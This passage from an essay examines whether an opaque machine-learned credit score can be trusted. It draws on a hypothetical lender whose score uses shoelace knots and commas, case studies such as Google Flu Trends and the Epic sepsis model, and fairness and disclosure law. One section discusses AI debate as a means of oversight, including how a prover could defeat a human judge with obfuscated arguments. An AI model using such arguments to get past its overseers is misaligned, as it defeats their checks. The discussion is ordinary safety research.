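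Grouping the features helps only at first. With five groups of 2,000, each group's total is on the correct side for about 81 per cent of applicants, so typically four of the five groups would be right, and the vote among the groups would have a ρ of only 2. But the prover must then defend each group, and the vote within a group is again almost even, about 1,016 to 984. Grouping would solve the problem only if each group had its own reason that a person could judge, such as haste or poor eyesight, in which case the pattern would have a compact cause.

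An unstable argument will not mislead the judge under this method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to show that an honest prover can win. Without stability, the method rejects good and bad arguments alike, so a lender that relied on it would refuse to use many patterns that would have kept working.

The guarantee also requires an honest prover to be able to judge every smaller claim correctly, which may be a harder condition for the lender to meet. This is reasonable for computer code or a long proof, where the answers exist even if people find them hard to work out, but much less so for a claim like "pen pressure will go with default in the new city", because the prover may have no better idea than the officer. In an online discussion, Irving adds that the prover and the estimator need similar abilities, because a much stronger prover could use arguments that the estimator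 can't handle.

A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected a mistake in an earlier version's main theorem. The mistake came from the definition of stability. Experiments have not yet shown how common obfuscated arguments are in practice. Irving says that experiments since the early debates have been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem.

### Letting people judge the assumptions

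A different proposal deals directly with patterns learned from data. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, notes that which of several equally accurate patterns ordinary training produces depends on technical reasons, such as which one the program finds most easily. Christiano would rather choose by what people find plausible. Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021), using her example of the huskies that all stand on snow.

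Z is a written set of assumptions, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf". The method would work as follows for the lender.

1. People say how plausible Z seems before they look at the loans. This gives a number, Prior(Z).
2. People read Z, take it as true, and say how likely each of a sample of old borrowers was to default. A network learns to imitate these answers and supplies them for the rest.
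3. A program searches for the Z with the highest value of

   log Prior(Z) + the sum over old loans of log P(y | x, Z)

   where P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who believes Z gives to the actual outcome y for a borrower with features x.
4. People use the winning Z to judge a random sample of new applicants. A network learns to imitate those judgements and applies them to the other applicants.

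Nobody has to study 80,000 loans at once. The network learns from a random sample of the new applicants, so it doesn't have to generalize across a distribution shift by itself. People decide what carries over from the old loans to the new ones by reasoning from Z.

In the easy version of the shoe-tying case, one Z might attribute the pattern to carelessness and another to the blurry camera. If the officer thinks carelessness is ten times as plausible, the first Z scores 2.3 higher on the first part of the formula, using natural logarithms. If both fit the old loans equally well, the first Z also scores higher overall, whether or not it is true.

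The data can outweigh the officer's judgment if the accounts make even slightly different predictions. If the camera is blurry at only one branch, the second account should better predict who defaults at other branches. An average advantage of 0.0001 per loan adds up to 8 over 80,000 loans, enough to outweigh a prior preference of nearly 3,000 to 1. The method would then correct the officer's mistake, provided that a person or a program had included the camera in some Z.

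In the harder version, Z would have to include an assumption about how each of the 10,000 features is related to default. One might be that people who press harder with the pen are slightly more likely to default, but the officer could just as easily believe the reverse. If every such assumption seems equally plausible, the first part of the formula is the same for every Z, and the program picks the Z that fits the old loans best, as ordinary training already does. The method improves on ordinary training only if people have some relevant sense of what is plausible, and according to premise 3, they have none in such cases.

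### Assumptions too long to read

Barnes calls imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm. She thinks the biggest problem with using text is that words may not convey some kinds of knowledge efficiently. A full description of how to recognise dogs would be extremely long, even though people are good at seeing. It is much less clear how to write instructions about protein folding that a person could follow.

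Z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts do. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label pictures of dogs. Instructions about individual pixels would be useless, but the person could do the task if parts of a network reliably detected floppy ears or a fluffy coat. Similarly, a loan officer might not need to understand commas if one part of the network measured carelessness.

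The notes would have to be right, though. A part that detects snow could be mislabelled "husky" and fit the training pictures just as well. Barnes hopes people would notice when the connections make no sense, for example if ears and fur had no effect on the supposed husky detector. The officer would find this harder, because a part labelled "carelessness" that measured camera blur might take in the same knots and commas as one that did measure carelessness.

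Christiano suggests that Z could be as large as a library if two AI systems debated what it implies about each case and quoted only the passages that mattered. But this depends on debate working, and the debaters could use obfuscated arguments about Z too. People who check a sample of new cases would also miss rare failures. If the system makes a disastrous mistake once in ten thousand answers and they check a thousand, they have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. Christiano accepts that his method mainly controls average quality and that rare failures need another remedy.

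In later comments on his post, he was less hopeful about making Z much easier to read than the model. He expected that a Z able to match an ordinary network's predictions would be about as large as the network and look "quite a lot like the weights". He wondered whether he had partly just restated the original problem. The weights for the lender's 10,000 features would fit in a document that the officer could read in full, but the officer would still have no way to judge whether they will hold next year.

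## Trusting a pattern for its track record

People constantly rely on things whose workings they cannot judge. Most drivers don't know how a fuel gauge works, and nobody can fully explain how they recognise a friend's face, but it seems reasonable for them to trust the gauge or their eyes. Perhaps the loan officer could treat the lender's score the same way. If the score has been right often enough, the officer may not need to know why pen pressure correlates with default, in which case premise 4 would be false.

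### Beliefs from a process that usually works

Philosophers call the view behind this reliabilism. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains that this fits our habit of accepting beliefs that come from seeing, remembering and careful reasoning, but not those from guesswork or wishful thinking. The process can make mistakes, as long as it is right much more than half the time, and the believer doesn't have to know how it works.

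A process might count as reliable because it has mostly been right so far, or because it would mostly be right across a range of situations, including some that have not arisen yet. The lender needs the second kind of reliability, but the pattern's track record directly shows only the first.

A process can also be reliable without anyone having evidence that it is. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no reason to think he has it. One day Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York. Goldman's theory seems to imply that this belief is justified, but most people feel that it is not. A lender that used an untested score would be in Norman's position, even if the score were excellent.

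In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapted reliabilism to computer simulations, which carry out too many steps for anyone to check. Under their version, computational reliabilism, researchers may believe a result from a reliable simulation even though nobody can follow how the simulation reached it. Unlike Goldman's theory, computational reliabilism requires researchers to be able to give reasons for trusting any test they use to show that the simulation is reliable.

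Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Researchers verify that the program computes what its designers intended, and validate its results against measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether quite different models of the same thing agree.
- **History.** They look at how well the same techniques have worked before.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the assumptions and say what range of results would be believable.

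Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One simulated individual people, and the other simulated whole populations connected by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, though 5 to 10 per cent more of the population was infected in the second. This is some evidence that the timing did not depend on the details of either simulation. But both started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in those conditions. Likewise, if the lender built two scores from the same old loans, both could depend on the same blurry camera.

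The lender can check its calculations and test its score on held-out loans, and it may know how other credit models have performed. But it has no expert who can judge a pattern involving commas.

### A face classifier with an impressive score

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), by one of the theory's founders, extends it to machine learning and argues that an impressive test score is not enough. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals, using more than 1,850 identity photographs. Its AUC was 0.954. To check for overfitting, Wu and Zhang trained the network again with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, no better than guessing. They also tried to allow for differences in lighting and clothing.

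Durán argues that this network's output does not justify concluding that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, which have no connection to the distance between someone's eyes. He therefore wants more than evidence of technical performance. He also wants evidence that a model fits established knowledge and that other researchers have been able to criticise it.

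This seems right about the faces, but it makes the theory less useful to the lender, because nothing in established knowledge connects commas with debt either. If a model needs such a connection to count as reliable, the lender has to know something about what its score is based on after all. If a model doesn't need one, Durán needs another reason to reject the face classifier. One possible reason is that its test was too weak. Using random labels made it unlikely that the network had merely memorised the photographs, but the test could have missed a systematic difference between the two sets.

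### Aspirin, lithium and the doctor's hunch

Medicine offers a good precedent for relying on something because evidence shows it works, without knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

Acting on plausible explanations has also harmed people. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison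 group. About half of all drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, even though each has a theory and earlier results in its favour.

Someone who insisted on explanations would therefore have rejected aspirin and accepted the surgery. If an opaque model detects more disease than a readable one, a hospital that chooses the readable one will miss some illnesses the other would have detected. Patients might still do better with some readable models, because doctors might make better use of a model they can follow, but the experiments with shaded words and apartment prices give little reason to assume this.

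The comparison with drugs supports the lender less than it seems to. A tablet of aspirin contains the same substance in every city, and human bodies change very slowly, so doctors have good reason to expect last year's results to hold next year, even if they don't know how aspirin works. The lender has no similar reason to think that knots and cameras will stay the same. Drug trials also measure what happens when doctors give the drug, whereas a held-out test measures only whether the score agrees with what has already happened.

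Human judgement is a second precedent. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too. They argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because these critics overestimate how well people can explain themselves. A radiologist may feel that a shadow looks wrong without being able to say why, and a loan officer who gives reasons for a refusal may have made them up afterwards.

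Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opposes the argument that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Even if the first premise is true, the second does not follow automatically, because people might also be too opaque for some decisions. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation.

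One reason to treat a machine-learned score differently from a person's judgment is that people's mistakes are more familiar. A manager knows that a loan officer may be tired, prejudiced or swayed by an applicant's appearance, and can watch for it. That experience would not prepare the manager for a score that suddenly rejects nearly every good applicant because of a new measuring device. A fault in the score also affects applicants at every branch that uses it, not just one officer's applicants.

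But familiar mistakes can go uncorrected for years, and in some ways a model is easier to test than a person. The lender can run the same application through its score a thousand times with small changes, but an officer would recognize the application the second time. The lender therefore still needs to test its score, and the comparison with people is a reason to test the officers too.

### Which cases count as similar

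A track record is always a record of some kind of case. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, point out that any process belongs to countless kinds, some more reliable than others. Smith looks out of the window on a sunny day and sees a maple tree. She has used her eyesight, identified a tree, recognised a species by its leaves, and looked through a solid window pane. People are good at some of these things and bad at others, so we need to know which one determines whether her belief is justified. Conee and Feldman think reliabilists have no principled answer.

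Suppose the lender's score is right for 97.7 per cent of all applicants, 51 per cent of those at a new branch, and 90 per cent of those who write in blue ink. An applicant who writes in blue ink at the new branch belongs to all three groups, and how far to trust her score depends greatly on which group's figure is used. The same problem arises when comparing a model with an expert. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that a doctor might be more reliable than a model for the whole population but less reliable for a particular community or disease, with no obvious reason to favour one comparison.

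Goldman replied to the general problem with the example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry watches and concludes that she has a reliable technique, though he could not describe it in detail. Henry is surely right, but he has watched her only in one gym, at one basket. He could infer little from this about how she would shoot outdoors in a strong wind. He would expect the wind to matter because he knows how a ball moves through the air, but the lender has no comparable knowledge about its features.

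The philosopher Jack Lyons suggests grouping cases by whatever affects how the process works, such as the lighting when someone is looking at something. This is sensible, but it requires already knowing what those factors are. The lender would have to know whether the score depends on the camera, the ink or the branch, which is part of what it hoped it wouldn't need to know.

Places differ in ways that only a local test may reveal. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It seemed successful in the United States, though reports suggest that some claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best. Its American record was clearly a poor guide to what Danish doctors would accept, but the mismatch doesn't prove that the system was wrong, since good doctors in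 different countries may treat the same cancer differently. According to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), whether a belief based on a model is justified depends on the model's accuracy where people use it, not on its test score.

The model can also change, because developers often retrain models on new data to deal with distribution shift. Hatherley warns that even small updates can have large effects. A doctor may enter the same details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and get different diagnoses. The old track record then describes a model that is no longer in use, and the newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better. Hatherley also describes research in which updates disrupted people's sense of when to rely on a system, and people working with the system did much worse until they adjusted.

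Reliability therefore gives people what *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls "defeasible reasons", which hold until something defeats them. The lender's difficulty is noticing when this has happened.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 cases chosen at random. If its true error rate is p, and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

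(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.1 per cent, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below roughly one in 1,000. After n cases without a mistake, the limit is about 3/n, so a limit of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases. Similar methods work when there are some mistakes. If the lender's score is right for 97.7 per cent of its 20,000 held-out loans, its true accuracy is probably within 0.2 percentage points of that.

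As with the archive's old loan files, these limits hold however the model works, but only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. A larger test from the same source would not extend them to other kinds of cases.

Averages can hide a complete failure. Suppose 5 per cent of applicants now come from the new branch, where a new measuring device has shifted every feature and the score is right only 51 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy is then

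0.95 × 97.7 + 0.05 × 51 = 95.4 per cent

Of every 1,000 applicants, the score would be wrong for about 22 of the 950 at the old branches and about 24 of the 50 at the new one. A manager might not worry, because overall accuracy would fall by little more than two points.

In practice the manager would not see the fall. The shifted features would lead the lender to reject nearly everyone at the new branch, and it would never learn whether those people would have repaid. Almost all of the few it accepted would repay, so the branch would have the best repayment record in the company even though the score was failing there.

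The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a similar mistake. A driver called Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the match as another success for the gauge. After many such successes, she decides that the gauge is reliable, but she has never compared it with anything else. Some philosophers say that her reasoning goes wrong because no result could have counted against the gauge. The case also falls under Mayo's general rule, in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, that a claim lacks support if people have done little or nothing to find its flaws.

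The lender could find this flaw without understanding pen pressure by lending to ten people chosen at random from those the score rules out at the new branch. If the score works there, only about 2 per cent of the people it rules out would repay, so the chance that three or more of the ten repay is about one in 800. If the device has shifted every feature, about half would repay, and that chance rises to 94 per cent.

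But the lender would have to think of checking the new branch separately. A random sample of ten loans from all its branches would probably include none from the new one. If the people for whom the score fails share something that the lender doesn't record, checking each branch separately won't reveal them. The lender would also have to wait for the loans to fall due, and would go on refusing good applicants in the meantime.

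### Evidence about the world, not the workings

Sullivan (2022, *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*) argues that people who complain about black boxes are often looking for the wrong kind of knowledge. One of her examples is a model that predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes from patients' records, more accurately but less transparently than its competitors. A doctor who wants to understand these illnesses lacks evidence that connects the things the model relies on with the illness itself, and a description of the network's inner calculations would not necessarily supply it. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty.

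Jensen (2026) explains in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan compares these models to the simplified toy models that scientists use to explore an idea. Until researchers reduce the link uncertainty, a model shows only how something could come about. In the lender's case, carelessness is a possible explanation of the knot pattern, and previous landlords' reports of lost keys would be evidence of a link.

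Sullivan is mainly concerned with using models to explain things, and a lender that only wants to predict can manage with less understanding. Still, her distinction means the lender doesn't have to choose between reading 10,000 weights and trusting the score blindly. It can gather evidence about shoes, cameras and debts without examining the model. However, that evidence would concern the grounds for the score, so the lender would be finding out why the pattern holds rather than doing without that knowledge.

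*Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* argues that when mistakes would be more serious, people need both stronger evidence from outside the model and more insight into how it works.

### Fifty million search terms

Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of a system that had a good track record and later failed. Google started it in 2008 to estimate, from people's searches, how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Search data was available immediately, while the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to appear.

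Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They compared 50 million common search terms, one at a time, with past CDC flu figures and kept the 45 that together fitted best. On later data held out from the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC figures.

With so many candidates, even a one-in-a-million coincidence would be expected to happen about 50 times. The held-out test protected well against pure coincidences, but much less well against terms that only followed the seasons. Searches about high-school basketball also rise in winter, and the team removed them by hand because they obviously had nothing to do with flu. Less obvious seasonal terms could have stayed in, and they would have kept predicting flu as long as it arrived in winter.

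In the spring of 2009 a new strain of flu spread outside the usual season, and the system badly underestimated it. Google revised the model, but David Lazer and colleagues report in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that its estimates were then too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, it predicted more than twice the proportion of doctor's visits for flu-like illness that the CDC recorded. A simple projection from the CDC's slightly older figures would have been more accurate.

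Lazer and colleagues suggest several causes. News reports about flu may have led healthy people to search for it. Google had also changed its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches and showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. These changes could increase flu searches even if no more people were ill. Outsiders could not determine how much each cause contributed, because Google had not published the full list of terms.

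Monitoring was unusually easy in this case because the official figures showed within weeks that the estimates were wrong. Even so, the overestimates went on for about two years. Someone who knew that the model depended on how people used Google's search engine could have predicted trouble as soon as the company changed it.

### Sepsis alerts and breast screening

Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, also supplied them with a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's own documents reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model independently at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

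The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, in 2,552 of which the patient developed sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

Wong and colleagues could show that the model worked badly without knowing why. Any hospital with good records could have run the same test before switching on the alerts. But a better result in Michigan would not have shown that the model worked in Texas.

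The Swedish MASAI trial tested an AI system for breast screening in a more demanding way. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists examine each woman's X-rays, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

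The researchers counted the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening. They published the interval cancer results in *The Lancet* in 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
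| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed about 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists. The difference in interval cancers, 82 against 93, could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the AI group would not do much worse, and it showed this.

Nobody had to know what the system looked for in the X-rays to judge its reliability. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, differences in their health or their hospitals cannot easily explain the results. If the system had relied on a scanner's mark instead of signs of cancer, it would probably have missed tumours, and many of these would have turned up later as interval cancers. A held-out test on old X-rays could not have checked for this in the same way.

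Radiologists read every examination in the trial, so it did not test the system alone. It also took place in one country, with particular equipment and a particular software version. A hospital elsewhere that relies on the result has to assume that its differences from the trial don't matter much. That assumption is fairly reasonable for breast tissue, which is similar in Sweden and Norway, but less reasonable for scanners.

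### When testing can replace reasons

| Kind of test | What it can show without the grounds | When that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the cases in question | Average accuracy, within known limits | The cases do not change, and no small group matters much more than the rest |
| Test at the place of use | Whether the model works there now | Conditions there stay much the same, and outcomes come to light for everyone |
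| Randomised trial | Whether people do better when someone uses the model | Later users have similar people, equipment and software |
| Continuous checks on random cases | Whether the model has stopped working | Outcomes arrive quickly, and people can afford the mistakes made before then |

All four conditions involve some knowledge of the world, but this is often much easier to get than knowledge of why a pattern holds. A hospital can know that its patients and scanners are the same as last year's without knowing which features of an X-ray a network uses. So the first mistake in premise 4 is the assumption that everyone who relies on a pattern has to judge why it holds.

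The lender is in a worse position than the hospital. Its applicants can change their behaviour, its outcomes take months or years to arrive, and it learns nothing about the people it refuses unless it lends to some of them anyway. It can still test the score at each new branch, make some loans at random, and stop using the score when the results get worse. This would limit its losses if the pattern failed, and the lender might never need to know why commas matter. But it would discover the failure after it happened rather than judge the pattern's reliability beforehand.

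## When an accurate pattern is still a bad reason

Suppose the lender somehow learned that the suspect knot would keep predicting default for decades, at every branch and through every recession. The woman who would have got her loan with a different knot could still ask whether the pattern's accuracy entitles the lender to refuse her.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants are careless and half of them default, while the other 800 are careful and 5 per cent of them default. Of these applicants, 160 careless people and 40 careful ones tie the suspect knot. Twenty of the careful ones have arthritis and cannot tie any other. The lender sees only knots and defaults, and it refuses all 200 people who tie the suspect knot. Of those it refuses, 82 (41 per cent) would have defaulted, compared with 58 of the 800 people it accepts (about 7 per cent).

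### No visible bearing on debt

The woman's most obvious objection is that shoes have nothing to do with repayment. The lender can reply that people with this knot default nearly six times as often as others, and that a plausible explanation would not make those figures any more accurate. Surgeons had a plausible explanation of breast cancer when they removed more tissue than they needed to.

That reply shows that the knot is relevant, but it leaves her with no way to defend herself. If the lender had refused her because of a low income, she could show a new employment contract. If it had said the knot was a sign of carelessness, she could show ten years of rent paid on time. But nobody knows why the knot matters, so she cannot tell what evidence would show that she is an exception, and 59 per cent of the people the lender refuses are exceptions.

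In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two properties of machine learning models that critics often confuse. They call a model inscrutable if its rules are too complicated for anyone to work through, and nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but cannot think of a sensible reason for them. Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person can trace in their head how the model would turn an applicant's details into a prediction. They avoid the word "counterintuitive" because they mean that intuition offers no guidance, not that it points the other way. They quote the lawyer Paul Ohm, who foresaw marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on what fruit those people eat for breakfast.

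A nonintuitive rule needs an explanation of why it is what it is, but Selbst and Barocas argue that existing laws and technical methods provide little more than descriptions of the rules. People then use their intuition to decide whether a rule is acceptable. Intuition works for rules that are obviously good or bad, but not for the merely strange ones, and finding those is often the reason for using machine learning.

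Some critics would let models use only features that cause the outcome. Selbst and Barocas doubt that this would help. Mood, sleep and food can all affect what a person does, so a rule based on causes could be as hard to make sense of as one based on correlations.

### What people call unfair

There is some evidence that ordinary people care a great deal about relevance. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people about COMPAS, the commercial score that American courts use. They asked whether it was fair to base someone's bail decision on each of ten kinds of information, such as the person's current charges, their friends' arrests, their school grades, or whether they often felt left out. Most respondents judged five of the ten unfair.

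The researchers proposed eight properties that might explain these judgements:

- whether the information can be assessed reliably
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether the person chose it
- whether it causes the outcome
- whether using it could trap people in a vicious cycle
- whether using it puts some social groups at a disadvantage
- whether it results from belonging to such a group

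In a pilot survey, respondents picked the properties that explained their answers. They cited relevance in 74 per cent of responses. Whether the feature causes the outcome and whether it can be assessed reliably were each cited in more than 40 per cent. Respondents cited the two properties about social groups less often. A simple model could predict with more than 85 per cent accuracy whether a person would call a feature fair, using only that person's ratings of the eight properties.

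Respondents often disagreed about whether a feature was fair, mostly because they disagreed about the facts, such as whether having friends with criminal records makes someone more likely to offend. They were much more alike in how they judged fairness from those beliefs. If the same is true of lending, finding out why the knot is associated with default might change some people's minds about whether using it is fair. However, the survey was about bail, and a feature can be unfair even if most people accept it.

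### Standing in for race, class or disability

The woman might also object that the knot is a disguised test of something else. In the example, a careful applicant with arthritis is certain to be refused, while about 97 per cent of other careful applicants get a loan.

Ordinary features have the same problem, as the lender can point out. Income is related to race and disability, and language models that screened job applicants treated their colleges largely as a sign of race. But a low income also makes a loan harder to repay, so people can weigh that fact against the harm to a disadvantaged group. They cannot do this with the knot, because they do not know what to weigh against the harm.

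In the harder version, nobody could find the disguised feature by reading the list. Suppose two equally large racial groups differ by 0.02 standard deviations on each of the 10,000 features. Any one feature would identify an applicant's race 50.4 per cent of the time, but the right sum of all of them would identify it 84 per cent of the time (Φ(1)). Deleting a few suspicious features would hardly change this. The default score might not use that information, so the lender would have to compare its refusals and mistakes across groups to find out.

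It can do that only if it knows which applicants belong to which group. A 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act lets companies use sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, but only if they take strict precautions and other data would not be enough.

This objection is stronger if we assume the knot will last. If the knot predicts default because arthritis keeps people out of well-paid work, it could keep doing so for decades, and each refusal might make those people a little poorer.

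### Judging her by what other people did

She has never failed to repay a loan, so she may feel penalised for the behaviour of strangers who tie the same knot. The lender can reply that every prediction about a person relies on data about other people. Even if she had missed three payments last year, the lender would still use other borrowers' records to decide what that meant.

The strongest form of the objection would therefore rule out all credit scoring. A weaker form seems more reasonable, namely that a lender should give more weight to how an applicant has handled money than to her resemblance to people who handled it badly. Her missed payments would then count for more than the knot, because they are part of how she has handled money.

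The concern that lenders misjudge individuals can also favour the more complicated model, even though it uses 10,000 senseless details and the rule about the knot uses only one. The rule about the knot wrongly refuses 118 people out of 200. In the harder version of the case, where half of all applicants default, only 2.3 per cent of the people the lender refuses would have repaid.

### Telling applicants about the knot

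Finally, nobody warned her. People who know that missed payments count against them can take care to pay on time, but she had no reason to think about her shoes. The lender could answer this objection by putting up a sign at the counter.

Everyone would also learn from the sign how to get a loan. Suppose 90% of the people who can change their knot do so.

| | Before the sign | After the sign |
|---|---|---|
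| Applicants with the suspect knot | 200 | 38 |
| Share of them who would default | 41% | 24% |
| Share of them who have arthritis | 10% | 53% |
| Default rate among people the lender accepts | 7% | 14% |

Tying a different knot doesn't make anyone more careful, so the same 140 people out of 1,000 would default. But the lender now accepts most of them, and more than half of the people it still refuses have arthritis. If the lender needs a default rate below 10 per cent to cover its costs, it has gone from making money to losing it.

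If only the careless applicants change their knots, the 40 who keep the suspect knot are all careful. Only 5 per cent of them would default, compared with 14 per cent of everyone else, so the lender would be refusing its safest applicants. Its old held-out test could not have shown this, because none of the borrowers in it had a reason to change their knots.

The objection about fairness has therefore become one about reliability. The knot could keep predicting default for decades only if applicants never found out that it mattered, so the lender's rule cannot be both lasting and public.

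Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, explain that such gaming is possible because there are usually several ways to change a feature, and the decision maker has only one of them in mind. The lender could avoid gaming by using features that applicants cannot change, such as whether their parents were ever arrested, but the survey suggests that people object to those because nobody chooses them. The best features for a public rule are hard for applicants to change without also becoming better risks, such as a record of paying on time. Applicants can easily change knots and commas without becoming better risks, and the same is true of some of the details used in digital-footprint credit scoring.

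Imitation is harder when there are thousands of features. To bring a typical total of 200 down to zero, a defaulter would have to shift 200 features by a full standard deviation each. Nobody could keep that up while writing by hand. But if the application were online, a program could fill it in for her with the right commas and at the right speed, and thousands of applicants could use the same program.

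### Reasons for having the rule

The lender can explain how it came to use the knot even if nobody can say why the knot matters. Selbst and Barocas recommend asking about the process behind a model, including what its developers tried and rejected and which constraints shaped their choices. Much of this leaves no trace in the finished model. They argue that when people cannot tell by intuition whether a rule is reasonable, developers can sometimes justify it by documenting that they took proper care.

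The lender's documents might show who decided to record shoes, whether anyone tested the rule with a second camera or thought of arthritis, and whether the lender had tried a short model without knots. In the X-ray studies, too, the warning signs were in the descriptions of the data. However, the lender would be writing about itself, and it could do all this carefully and still have no reason that connects knots with debt.

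In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019), the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg makes the related argument that explanation is important when an institution makes its rules. Discussions of explanation tend to focus on the person who receives a decision. People who have to explain their criteria to colleagues and the public are more likely to notice bad assumptions and criteria that do not serve the purpose. This exchange breaks down if a program produces the criteria. For example, the lender's managers could explain why they want to predict default, but not why commas count towards the prediction.

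In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a legal right that would cover high-risk inferences, such as those that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. A company would have to justify such an inference in advance by explaining why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable.

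Even a perfect track record would satisfy only the accuracy requirement. The lender would still have to justify recording people's shoes and using them to decide about loans. The proposal separates questions that are easily confused, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable, and respondents to the bail survey did not clearly agree about many features.

### The duty to give reasons in the United States

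In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, already require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse an applicant credit. Barocas and colleagues quote the requirement that a lender "must disclose the actual reasons for denial". Lenders usually list no more than four reasons. The regulation's sample form offers reasons such as "length of employment" and "unable to verify income".

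A lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. Under the official commentary on the regulation, it must disclose a factor such as the age of her car even if she cannot see what that has to do with creditworthiness. In the easy version of the case, "type of shoelace knot" would therefore be a specific and truthful reason, though it would not explain why the knot mattered. These rules address secrecy but do not make nonintuitive factors easier to understand.

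In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees these rules, issued guidance that lenders could not avoid giving specific reasons by saying that their algorithms were too complex to understand. In further guidance in 2023, it warned lenders not to tick a reason on the sample form if it was not the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both documents as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

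They were among 67 guidance documents that the bureau withdrew that day, mainly because its new policy was not to issue guidance. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau did not question the content or conclusions of any of them in its withdrawal notice. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal a statute or a regulation, so lenders still have to give specific reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's official guidance on how that duty applies to a model like the one with 10,000 features.

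### European rights to an explanation

In the European Union, such rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about what that meant. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

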